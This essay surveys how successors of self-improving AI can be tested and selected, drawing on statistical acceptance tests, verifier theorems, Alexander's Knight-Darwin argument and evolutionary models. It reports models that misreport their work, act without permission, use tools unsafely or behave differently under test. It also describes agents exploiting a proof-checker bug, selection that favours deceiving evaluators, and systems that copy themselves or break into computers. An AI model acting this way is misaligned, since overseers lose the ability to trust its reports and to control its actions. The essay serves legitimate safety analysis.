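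A strict rule can also block the path to a better version. An SGM would have rejected both setbacks on the branch that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent. A system can avoid this by archiving rejected versions as possible parents and using the strict test only to decide which version goes into service.

A fixed allowance may eventually stop the chain of successors. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt can provide only a limited amount of evidence, and the shares of the allowance add up to a fixed total, the chain will accept only a finite number of changes. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the chain will stop.

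### Thousands of tests of the wrong thing

The 3,700 tests must be independent samples of the work the successor will do. Suppose a tenth of that work is of a kind missing from the tests, and the successor is 30 points worse on that part but 2 points better on everything else. Its overall performance falls by 1.2 points, but running more of the same tests would only make us surer that it has improved. AlphaGo Zero's test, which used only the champion as an opponent, had a similar gap.

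An average can also hide rare disasters. If a successor destroys its backups once in every 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once in 3,700 tests is about 31%. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

Building the next successor is the hardest part of a successor's work to test by sampling. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, an agent's coding score was only weakly related to the quality of its descendants, so even thousands of coding tests may be weak evidence of whether later generations will keep improving.

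A successor may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Its test results may therefore be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour, even if the tasks are realistic.

### A candidate that contradicts its verifier

An automatic acceptance test, or verifier, is itself a program. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether a verifier that reaches a verdict on every possible candidate could accept every real improvement and nothing else.

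Suppose the predecessor fails a task. A candidate can contain a copy of the verifier and run it on its own code. If the verifier accepts the candidate, the candidate fails the task, and if the verifier rejects it, the candidate completes the task. The verifier has therefore either accepted a program that is no better or rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own code, guarantees that such a candidate exists.

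For a single candidate, this is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. But they show that no verifier can do even the easier job of picking one improvement from any list that contains one. The program that writes the list can make every candidate useless except one, which works only if the verifier doesn't pick it.

Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the verifier is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the verifier's code may stop anyone from constructing the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a system that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that consults a person, although people make mistakes too.

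The result rules out a perfect automatic verifier, but not a useful one. Both a proof checker and an SGM can miss improvements, and an SGM measures performance only on a specified set of tests.

The contradiction disappears if the verifier gives each candidate a time limit and considers only a fixed number of candidates. It can then run them all and see which do better. The candidate that caused the contradiction would have to run the whole verifier inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows.

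### Measured progress and real decline

The fixed limits create a different problem, which Moser and colleagues illustrate with a chain of replacements that each raise the measured score but lower the true one.

Imagine a program that can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Its true score is ten and its measured score is zero. The next version solves one task quickly but loses the ability to solve another, so its measured score rises to one and its true score falls to nine. After five such replacements, the program solves five tasks quickly and can't solve the other five at all, so both scores are five.

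No version in this chain tries to fool the verifier. An SGM wouldn't prevent the decline either, because every replacement does improve the score the SGM measures. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost abilities. The chain can recover them only if it has kept an earlier version. It is still unknown how quickly a system could decline between these checks if it adapted to their timing.

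A time limit is only one way a score can differ from what people want. Pu and colleagues describe research in which AI-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. They also report that a coding project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed an agent's behaviour, while tests selected to detect such changes rejected 59.9%.

### When evaluation falls behind

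Genewein and colleagues argue that the Evaluation Problem, the lack of tests that can keep pace with AI, may stall recursive self-improvement, or misdirect it if systems learn to exploit the tests. People can compare an AI's answer with a human solution only on problems that humans can still solve.

More advanced work also takes longer to test. If each test were a week-long research project, running 9,500 of them one after another would take more than 180 years. Running them in parallel would take less time but the same computing power.

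Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create new tests, or measuring progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Scientific discoveries are too rare to give frequent feedback. AI-made tests are easier to produce in large numbers, but Pu and colleagues cite evidence that when one AI sets tasks and another solves them, the two can increasingly agree on wrong answers.

Even tests that people have checked can be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark used in many experiments on self-rewriting agents. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training.

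Flawed tests can hide a real improvement, and problems a successor has seen before can make it look better than it is. The flaws matter most at high scores, where a better successor would have to show its improvement on tasks that earlier models failed. On a flawed test, a system that remembers the expected answer could outscore one that solves the problem correctly in a different way.

AI is meanwhile doing more of the work that produces successors. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. The figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots, and they don't measure how well Claude did the work. But if they are roughly right, candidates may soon arrive faster than people can check them. People would then have to slow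 the work down or leave more of the checking to AI.

### OpenAI rejects GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also acted without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

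Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work (Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). These results may be connected, because a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more likely to exceed its authority. The model might have passed a test based on one average score, because its greater ability could have outweighed its faults, but OpenAI treated honesty and respect for limits as separate requirements.

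Rejecting GPT-6 Astra's successor delayed OpenAI but did not leave it without a working model, because GPT-6 Astra stayed in service. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). That is also about the median time a model has recently spent at the top of Epoch AI's index. A developer under pressure from rivals may therefore lose ground from even a short delay, and be tempted to lower its standards.

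The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had some of the same problems. OpenAI found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It is unclear whether it was more honest than the model OpenAI had rejected. At least one result was worse than the predecessor's, so OpenAI evidently needed more than a result-by-result comparison to decide to release it.

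Public release may also be too late for the most important test, because a model can help build its successor while only company staff are using it. Mint notes that many known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI introduced an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company, it checked the model's behaviour and built a system called Control Room, which monitors the models' work and can stop it (Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026)). These precautions matter more for GPT-6.2 Astra than for earlier models because it is the first model OpenAI has released that the company rates "High" for the ability to improve AI.

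### Would a rival be a better tester?

The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a builder can reject its own successor, but we can't tell from one rejection how many bad successors a builder accepts. A rival has more reason to look for faults and may find some that the builder misses, as the program trained to beat KataGo did.

In the earlier survival calculation, a single line had about a 90% chance of surviving 100 replacements if the builder's test caught 90% of fatal flaws. If a second tester independently catches 90% of the flaws the builder misses, that chance rises to about 99%. If the second tester is also blind to half of those missed flaws and catches 90% of the rest, the chance rises only to about 95%. If it has all the builder's blind spots, the chance stays at about 90%.

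Rival AI systems may be less independent than their separate ownership implies, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A rival that uses a different testing method, such as searching for attacks instead of grading ordinary answers, may therefore help more than one that only uses a different model.

Rivals also have less access to the successor. Its builder can inspect the training records and test it before anyone uses it, but is unlikely to let a rival do the same. A rival can test the successor freely after release, but by then it may already have replaced its predecessor. Rivals can also gain by exaggerating faults, which could lead the builder to reject a good successor.

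Outside testers who don't sell a competing model avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The institute found that, in a simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack other organisations' software supply chains without permission (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). These testers can report faults, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

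Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that showed the same gap between finding a fault and being able to act on it. AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers thought the agents could have contained it if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters.

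Rivals are likely to be better than the builder at finding some faults, but they are poor judges of whether to accept the successor. The most useful evidence they can provide is a failure that others can reproduce, just as anyone can replay a game that KataGo lost. The decision is safer with someone who has access to the model and doesn't profit from its release or rejection.

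## A formal argument that AGIs need more than one parent

Rivals and outside testers may catch flaws that a builder misses. There is also a mathematical argument for having more than one AGI build a successor. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, argues that a line of idealised AGIs must eventually end if each one builds the next by itself and knows that everything the next one believes is true.

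The law in the title comes from biology. Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight held that no species can continue forever if each organism has only one parent. Even plants that normally self-pollinate occasionally cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that shields the pollen.

### Counting past the finite numbers

Ordinals continue counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and, further on, ω·2, ω·3 and ω². The only fact about ordinals that the proof needs is that no sequence of them can go down forever. For example, any step down from ω lands on a finite number, and if that number is a trillion, at most a trillion steps remain.

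Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs. A program is a valid notation if everything it prints is also a valid notation. The valid notations are the smallest set that fits this rule, which excludes a program that prints itself. A notation's ordinal is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of everything it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
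| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | End | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | Print('End') | 2 |
| P_ω, which starts with End and keeps wrapping the last program in another Print | all the programs above, and so on forever | ω |
| Print(P_ω) | P_ω | ω + 1 |
| A program that starts with P_ω and keeps wrapping | P_ω, Print(P_ω), and so on forever | ω·2 |

No program can print all the valid notations and nothing else. If one did, it would itself be a valid notation, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

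The notations therefore represent ever larger ordinals, and no AGI can recognize all the valid ones. An AGI knows a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows, and it is *truthful* if everything it knows is true. Alexander defines an AGI's rank as the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the notations it knows to be valid.

An AGI that knew only the finite notations to be valid would have rank ω. To rank higher, it would have to notice the pattern in them and write P_ω. Alexander argues that large increases in rank take creativity and the ability to generalise, because an AGI can already repeat any method it knows any number of times.

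### Why a parent outranks its child

Suppose a truthful AGI, X, builds another truthful AGI, Y, without help. X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful.

1. If someone shut Y in an empty room and told it to list forever the notations it knows to be valid, Y would produce some list.
2. Since X knows Y's code, it can write a program P that prints the same list. X doesn't have to run P. It can write a general program that simulates an AGI in an empty room, and paste in Y's code.
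3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list is a valid notation. P prints nothing else, so X knows that P is a valid notation too.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything on the list. By definition, that is Y's rank.
5. X's rank is greater than the ordinal of every notation that X knows to be valid, including P. X therefore ranks above Y.

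For example, if Y knows only the finite notations, its rank and P's ordinal are both ω. X also knows that Print(P) is valid and that it can keep wrapping P in this way, so X's rank is at least ω·2.

Building Y partly at random doesn't avoid the result. If X doesn't know which of several candidates Y will be, but knows that Y will be truthful, then X must know that every candidate is truthful, so the proof applies to each of them.

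If Y builds its own child in the same way, and each descendant does the same, the ranks keep falling. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so the line of descendants must end. The argument also applies to an AGI that rewrites itself, if it knows in advance the new version's code and that the new version is truthful.

The proof sets no limit on the number of generations before a line of AGIs ends. An AGI of rank ω² could have a child of rank ω·1,000,000, and the line could then continue for about a million generations, losing one ω each time. According to Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2013), mathematical machines can form chains like this of any finite length, with each machine knowing the next one's code and truthfulness. A real line of AGIs might therefore never get near the end. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander's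 earlier paper with the rigorous version of the proof, goes too far in concluding that the result seems to disprove, or at least severely limit, the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

### Two parents who keep secrets

The theorem need not apply to an AGI with two parents. Suppose X and another AGI, X′, build Y together, each writing part of the code and hiding it from the other. Neither parent knows all of Y's code, so neither can write the program P. If the parents trust each other, both can still trust Y. Y might then outrank both of them, although Alexander shows only that his proof doesn't rule this out.

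Two AGIs built by the same AGI can produce a child that outranks them both, but perhaps not one that outranks their own parent. Suppose X₀ alone built X and X′, and knows their code and that they are truthful. X₀ may then be able to work out what each will write when they build a child, Y. If so, X₀ knows Y's code and that Y is truthful, so X₀ outranks Y.

The same reasoning suggests a limit on what a child of unrelated parents can know. An AGI that knew everything X and X′ know between them would know both parts of Y's code and that Y is truthful, so it would outrank Y. Y may therefore know more than either parent, but not more than the two together. The limit should also hold for later generations if the group stays isolated, because the founders' combined knowledge would be enough to work out every descendant's code. A group whose founders know different things starts with more knowledge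 to combine.

The parents also have to keep their code secret from each other. If X and X′ share their code, each knows all of Y's code, and Y ranks below both. A cooperative network whose members share everything therefore counts as a single parent, however many members it has. Group-Evolving Agents, the coding system in which two parents share their experience, wouldn't meet the secrecy requirement either, because each parent sees the other's changes before it edits its own code.

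It is unclear where the parents' trust would come from. They can't both know each other's full code and truthfulness, because each would then outrank the other. At least one parent must trust the other without that knowledge. The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, since neither parent can inspect the part the other wrote. Real builders would give up a useful check to avoid a limit they might never reach.

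### What the rank leaves out

The rank measures only mathematical knowledge. Alexander accepts that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it than intelligence, and he agrees with the AI researcher Pei Wang that an AGI is much more than a set of mathematical facts. But he replies that a general AI should at least be able to attempt to name large ordinals, so the rank measures one of its abilities.

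A child can rank below its parent and still be faster and better at solving problems. It could even be so fast that the parent couldn't simulate it in practice. Alexander compares this with a mathematical game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra. The hydra grows more heads and seems to get stronger, but it always dies eventually. The descendants of a lone AGI might likewise look better with each generation while their mathematical knowledge shrank. But if the lost knowledge concerned only enormous ordinals, the builders might not care.

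The proof also assumes that the child learns nothing from outside. Alexander gives the example of an agent that accepts a large ordinal because its mathematics professor vouched for it. A child with a good professor could end up with a higher rank than its parent had when it built the child.

In the 2019 paper, Alexander answers that a machine has made only finitely many observations at any moment, so we could tell the parent about all of them. If the parent also trusted what the child had learned from them, it would outrank the child again. But this compares the child with a better-informed parent than the one that built it. If each generation learns something new before building the next, ranks need not fall from one generation to the next.

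The theorem's least realistic condition is that the parent knows its child is truthful. Today's language models sometimes state falsehoods, and nobody can prove that the next model won't. The theorem doesn't apply to a line of AGIs that accepts successors because they did well in tests, even if the tests are excellent.

This condition also explains why an AGI that copies itself isn't a counterexample. If an AGI knows its own code, it can print an exact copy, which has the same rank. The copy can do the same, so the copying can continue forever. But the AGI can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, and by the same proof it would outrank itself, which is impossible.

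The logician William Reinhardt had already shown that an idealised machine can't know both that it is truthful and what its code is, though it can know either one. In the 2013 paper, Alexander constructed a truthful machine that knows its own code but doesn't know that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson had earlier proved that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. The Löbian obstacle is a similar limit on what an agent can prove about a successor that reasons the same way.

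### Endless chains of theories

Alexander's theorem seems to conflict with the infinite, though artificial, sequences of formal systems that offer a way around the Löbian obstacle. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives an example. Theory n in the sequence has the usual axioms of arithmetic plus one stating that if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then theory n + 1 is consistent. Theory n can check this condition mechanically, so it proves that theory n + 1 is consistent. If set theory is consistent, every theory in the sequence is true.

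This doesn't contradict Alexander, because knowing that a child is consistent is weaker than knowing that it is truthful. But the weaker knowledge may be enough for some purposes. Each theory in Fallenstein's chain can also prove that if the next theory proves that something never happens, then it never does, provided that a computer could recognise the event if it did happen.

Fallenstein points out that an agent with a goal such as not destroying the world could use these theories to approve an endless line of successors. From some point on, the theories all have the same strength by a standard measure based on ordinals. So a line of lone parents might go on forever if each parent needed a guarantee only against particular disasters.

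*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses *2-consistency*, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than truth. No computer program can list an endless chain of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. If isolated AIs each build the next without using random numbers, a program can list the whole line by simulating the first AI. For such a line, this result leads to almost the same conclusion as Alexander's, without any measure of intelligence.

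*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves a theorem even closer to Alexander's. It concerns theories that are right about all statements of the form "for every set of whole numbers, …". The claim that one of Alexander's notations is valid can take this form. Among such theories above a certain basic strength, there is no endless chain in which each theory proves that the next is right about all such statements, whether or not a program can list the chain. The theories can therefore be ranked by ordinals, much as Alexander ranks AGIs.

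In another 2020 paper, *Self-referential theories*, Alexander proved that there are infinite descending families of true theories in which each theory states the code and truth of those below it, though he didn't construct one. Such families are impossible if the theories can express statements about computable ordinals (those that programs can represent) and include some basic facts about them. An AGI with a broad knowledge of mathematics would know these facts, so Alexander's theorem would apply to it.

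### Variety, control and certainty

Alexander speculates that his theorem supports two opposite pieces of advice. People who want AGIs to keep producing capable successors should create many different ones that can work together. People who worry about losing control should limit the variety and, in the extreme case, build only one AGI or keep several perfectly isolated from each other, to restrict how far any of them could reproduce.

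Competition alone doesn't help with this problem. Rivals that never build anything together are all lone parents, and each of their lines must eventually end if every parent has to know that its successors are truthful. A network that shares all its code has the same problem. The theorem supports something between the two, where separate AGIs with different knowledge build successors together. This support for variety and collaboration is weak, because a lone line might last for millions of generations and the collaborators would have to trust code they couldn't see.

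The theorem is a clearer objection to a single line that accepts a successor only when it is certain the successor is truthful, because such a line can't continue forever without outside knowledge. Its members can settle for a weaker guarantee, such as Fallenstein's, or rely on tests and accept some risk of a bad replacement. Alexander's argument doesn't weaken the case for a single line that already relies on tests.

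## What selection favours when AIs design their descendants

A competing population doesn't need the certainty that Alexander's lone parent AI does, because selection removes the successors that do badly. But this produces a working AGI only if the systems that do well are the ones that work as intended, and their descendants continue to work as intended.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts biologists' mathematical theory of selection to AIs that design other AIs. In its model, a system's *fitness* is the amount of computing power that people allot to its descendants, so a useless system can be very fit if its descendants get a lot of computing power.

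### When average fitness has to rise

Suppose half of a population has fitness 1, the other half has fitness 3, and all children are exact copies of their parents. The average fitness is 2. A generation later, the fitter type makes up three-quarters of the population and the average is 2.5. *Fisher's fundamental theorem*, which the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, gives the size of the increase:

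change in average fitness = Var(f) / ⟨f⟩

Here ⟨f⟩ is the average fitness and Var(f) is the variance of fitness, the average squared distance from ⟨f⟩. In the example the variance is 1, so the increase is 1/2. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall.

The *Price equation* drops the assumption that children are exact copies. It applies to any trait z:

change in average z = Cov(f/⟨f⟩, z) + E(z′ − z)

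The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have more descendants. In the second term, z′ is the average value of the trait among a parent's children. E averages the difference between children and parents, giving more weight to parents with more descendants.

If the trait is fitness itself, the first term is Fisher's increase, but the second term can outweigh it. Suppose the systems with fitness 3 design children with an average fitness of 2, while the others still copy themselves. The second term is then ¾ × (2 − 3), or −0.75, and average fitness falls from 2 to 1.75. Selection still favours the fitter systems just as strongly, but they design children less fit than themselves.

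In biology, the second term is small if mutations are rare. An AI may redesign its successor completely in one generation, so the term can be large and either positive or negative. Designers normally try to improve their successors, so the term may often be positive, but Fisher's theorem no longer guarantees progress.

In biology, a type with fewer offspring can win if enough of them resemble their parent. Suppose a fragile organism has four offspring, of which 40% resemble it and the rest are infertile, while a hardier one has two offspring, of which 90% resemble it. The fragile type multiplies by 1.6 per generation and the hardier one by 1.8, so the hardier type takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. By the same arithmetic, a less capable AI that reproduces reliably can outcompete a more capable one whose successors usually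 fail.

### A tree of possible programs

Harris represents AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree. Each point is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, but nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing.

Each program has a fixed probability of designing each possible successor. People can't change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. If a program has fitness 2 and designs successor A 70% of the time and successor B 30% of the time, one unit of it leaves 1.4 units of A and 0.6 of B.

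Without further assumptions, fitness can fall to zero. The simplest case is a single line of descent in which each version is worse than the last, so there are no alternatives to select from. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this. If every program designs only successors with a half or a third of its own fitness, selection will favour those with half, but the average will still approach zero.

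A temporary fall in performance may also be necessary for later success, as it was on the branch that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent. Harris therefore measures a program's prospects by its descendants as well as by its own fitness.

### The lineage exponent

If one unit of a program leaves Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, the program's *lineage exponent* is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. This is the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. If line A triples once and then stays the same size, while line B doubles every generation, A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

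| Generation | Line A | Line B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 99.7% |

Line A has an exponent of 1 because its early gain matters less and less, while line B has an exponent of 2. Harris proves that a line with a higher exponent than all its rivals combined eventually takes over the population. Anyone who kept only the leader after the first generation would have discarded line B.

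The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates coding agents by their descendants, which is a practical way to try to avoid this mistake. But no finite record can determine a line's exponent. If line B stopped growing after generation 10, its exponent would also be 1.

The exponent also shows how a population can survive a bad successor. Fitness multiplies across generations, so a single line ends as soon as one version has fitness zero. Within a generation, a lineage's fitness is the average of its branches' fitness, weighted by size. If a lineage has ten equal branches with fitness 2 and one drops to zero, the lineage still grows by a factor of 1.8.

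A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. The ranks in Alexander's theorem must fall from parent to child, but a lineage exponent can stay the same forever, so Harris's model doesn't require a line of lone parents to end.

### Keeping a copy that doesn't change

Harris finds that almost the whole population does eventually have a fitness close to the maximum reachable value if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a *locked copy*, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. He calls the second condition *η-locking*.

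Suppose this maximum is 2 and η is 10%. The locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. Programs with fitness 1.9 or less multiply more slowly. Unlocked programs above 1.9 lose at least a tenth of their descendants to the locked group, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 1.8. The locked copies therefore take over, and the same argument works for 1.99 or any other threshold just below 2.

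The reachable maximum covers only programs that the first system and its descendants will eventually design. If none of those is an AGI, selection won't produce one.

Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a 10% chance of producing a child at least as fit as itself, the long-run growth factor is guaranteed to be at least 10% of the maximum. If the maximum is 2, that guaranteed minimum is 0.2, so the population could still shrink by four-fifths per generation.

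It also matters whether fitness has an upper limit. Suppose 10% of each new champion's descendants are locked copies, 10% are copies of a far better champion and 80% are duds with zero fitness. If fitness has no limit and rises fast enough, each new champion's descendants outnumber all the earlier locked copies. Average fitness then grows without bound, but nearly 80% of the population in every generation are duds. People could prevent this by capping the computing power that any one program's descendants get.

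The model also treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a small branch never dies out by chance. In a real population of ten systems that each have a 1% chance of making a locked copy, about 90% of generations would produce none. Builders can avoid relying on luck by keeping an archive.

### High fitness and the wrong behaviour

The fittest programs may not be the most useful. Harris proves that if a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and is bounded above and below, average usefulness converges to the expected usefulness at the highest fitness. Suppose usefulness rises until fitness reaches 8, then falls because higher scores come from exploiting the test. If the maximum fitness is 10, the population will still move to 10, where programs are less useful than at 8.

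Rare disasters are a separate problem, because if only 0.01% of a million systems are dangerous, there are still 100 dangerous systems. Harris shows that if the possible harm has no limit, expected usefulness can be terrible even when almost every system has the highest fitness.

He then considers a population in which people decide which systems reproduce. He assumes that fitness is the sum of genuine capability and deception of the evaluators, and that children inherit the two independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, selection drives both to their maximum reachable values.

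Suppose capability contributes up to 10 and deception up to 2. A fully capable honest system then multiplies by 10 each generation, while an equally capable deceptive one multiplies by 12. If the two start with equal shares and copy themselves exactly, the honest system has about 2.5% of the population after 20 generations. The deceptive system only has to mislead evaluators into giving it more computing power, which it can do without a plan or a desire for power.

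Selection favours the honest system instead if evaluators catch the deceptive one more than one time in six and give it nothing when they do. The deceptive system then multiplies by less than 10, and the honest system takes over. But evaluators would mostly remove the clumsy deceivers, and those that remained would be harder to catch. Harris's model doesn't cover this contest between evaluators and deceivers, because it fixes each program's fitness.

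### Objective criteria

Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by allotting computing power according to performance on a well-defined computational task. If the task is multiplying numbers, for example, a program that gets the right answers would not gain more computing power by also misleading an evaluator.

He accepts that systems could still game such a task. His proof covers this case too, because it holds whatever the second part of fitness is. If exploiting a bug in the test adds to a system's score independently of its capability, selection will maximise both. The Hayek machine rewarded only solved puzzles, yet its agents learned to exploit bugs that created money.

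Objective criteria still have an advantage. People can repair a faulty test and run it again, whereas a system that is good at misleading people may also mislead those who investigate it. A language model that grades answers isn't an objective criterion, though, because other systems can learn which answers it scores highly.

The larger difficulty is that much of what builders want has no exact test. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program runs quickly, but it can't easily check whether an assistant understood an ambiguous request. If fitness measures only what can be tested exactly, selection does nothing to preserve the rest.

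### What sharing would change

Harris's results concern only competition. His AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to one another. Each program also has one parent, so two lineages can't combine their code. The model therefore can't represent a cooperative network, and it doesn't show that competition works better than cooperation.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that sharing weakens selection. If AI developers freely adopt each other's improvements, lines of descent mix, and the success of one line is weaker evidence about its own design. A network that shares everything would show less of the convergence Harris proves, though a deceptive habit could spread through sharing without selection.

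Treating fitness as fixed is another simplification. In rock, paper, scissors, how well a strategy does depends on what the other players choose, and the same may be true of AIs that compete for customers or attack each other's weaknesses. Their population could then keep cycling through the same strategies, even with locked copies.

### Breeding AIs like dogs

Boudry and Friederich respond to fears that competition will breed selfish, power-seeking AIs. They accept that AI development can meet the minimum conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. But dog breeding meets them too, and many dogs are gentle because breeders stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. The traits that selection produces depend on who controls reproduction and what they select for.

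They argue that selection needn't favour selfishness while people choose which systems reproduce, even if companies compete fiercely. Aviation, for example, became safer under competition because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They don't claim that controlled breeding is safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed AIs to kill.

The comparison with aviation is less reassuring when customers can't see the fault as easily as they can see a plane crash. An AI that gives a flattering account of its own work may please its users. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are harder to understand than aircraft, but reply that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding genetics. They also mention that some potato varieties bred this way turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

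They doubt that deception would build up over generations. An AI that hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. They also see no compelling reason why each generation would become slightly more selfish without the designers selecting against it.

Harris's model resolves the first objection, because a system can gain from misleading evaluators even with no selfish aim to hide. The second objection still stands, because the model leaves out how designers respond. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest, but released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had some of the same problems. Designers do select against dishonesty, but they may accept some of it in a system with other strengths.

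### When people no longer control reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and argue that it may emerge soon. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control.

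Harris's mathematics works for any fixed fitness function, so it can describe either scenario. But in an ecosystem, fitness would depend on whatever helped a system make and keep copies of itself, such as obtaining computing power or avoiding deletion. Selection could then produce very capable systems without favouring the work their builders planned. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs which "go feral" in this way would be dangerous. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, but those plans needn't match what people intended.

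The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how reliable breeding is and how close the ecosystem scenario is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems resembles the one he and Friederich had drawn, but he thinks the biologists overstate how near the danger is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can fail even while people remain in control. Evaluators have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Copying makes these failures more frequent. If testing misses a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks, and the selected AI is copied a million times, with each copy doing one task a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day. Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off between an AI's usefulness and people's ability to control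 it, so selection for usefulness may gradually reduce control.

They describe how one scenario could lead to the other. Deception gives an AI influence over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with inherited variations. They cite experiments in which current systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They say these abilities did not result from evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences.

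Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers to check for the transition by looking for AIs that face selection and can create new copies, pass on code or memories, vary what they pass on and reach outside resources. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents inherit modified code and face selection, but a human-written program selects which of them reproduce.

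Rana and Singh would forbid AIs to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require developers to record which code, memories and tools each version inherited. If a flaw appeared, these records would help developers find other systems that might have it, including ones that had passed every test.
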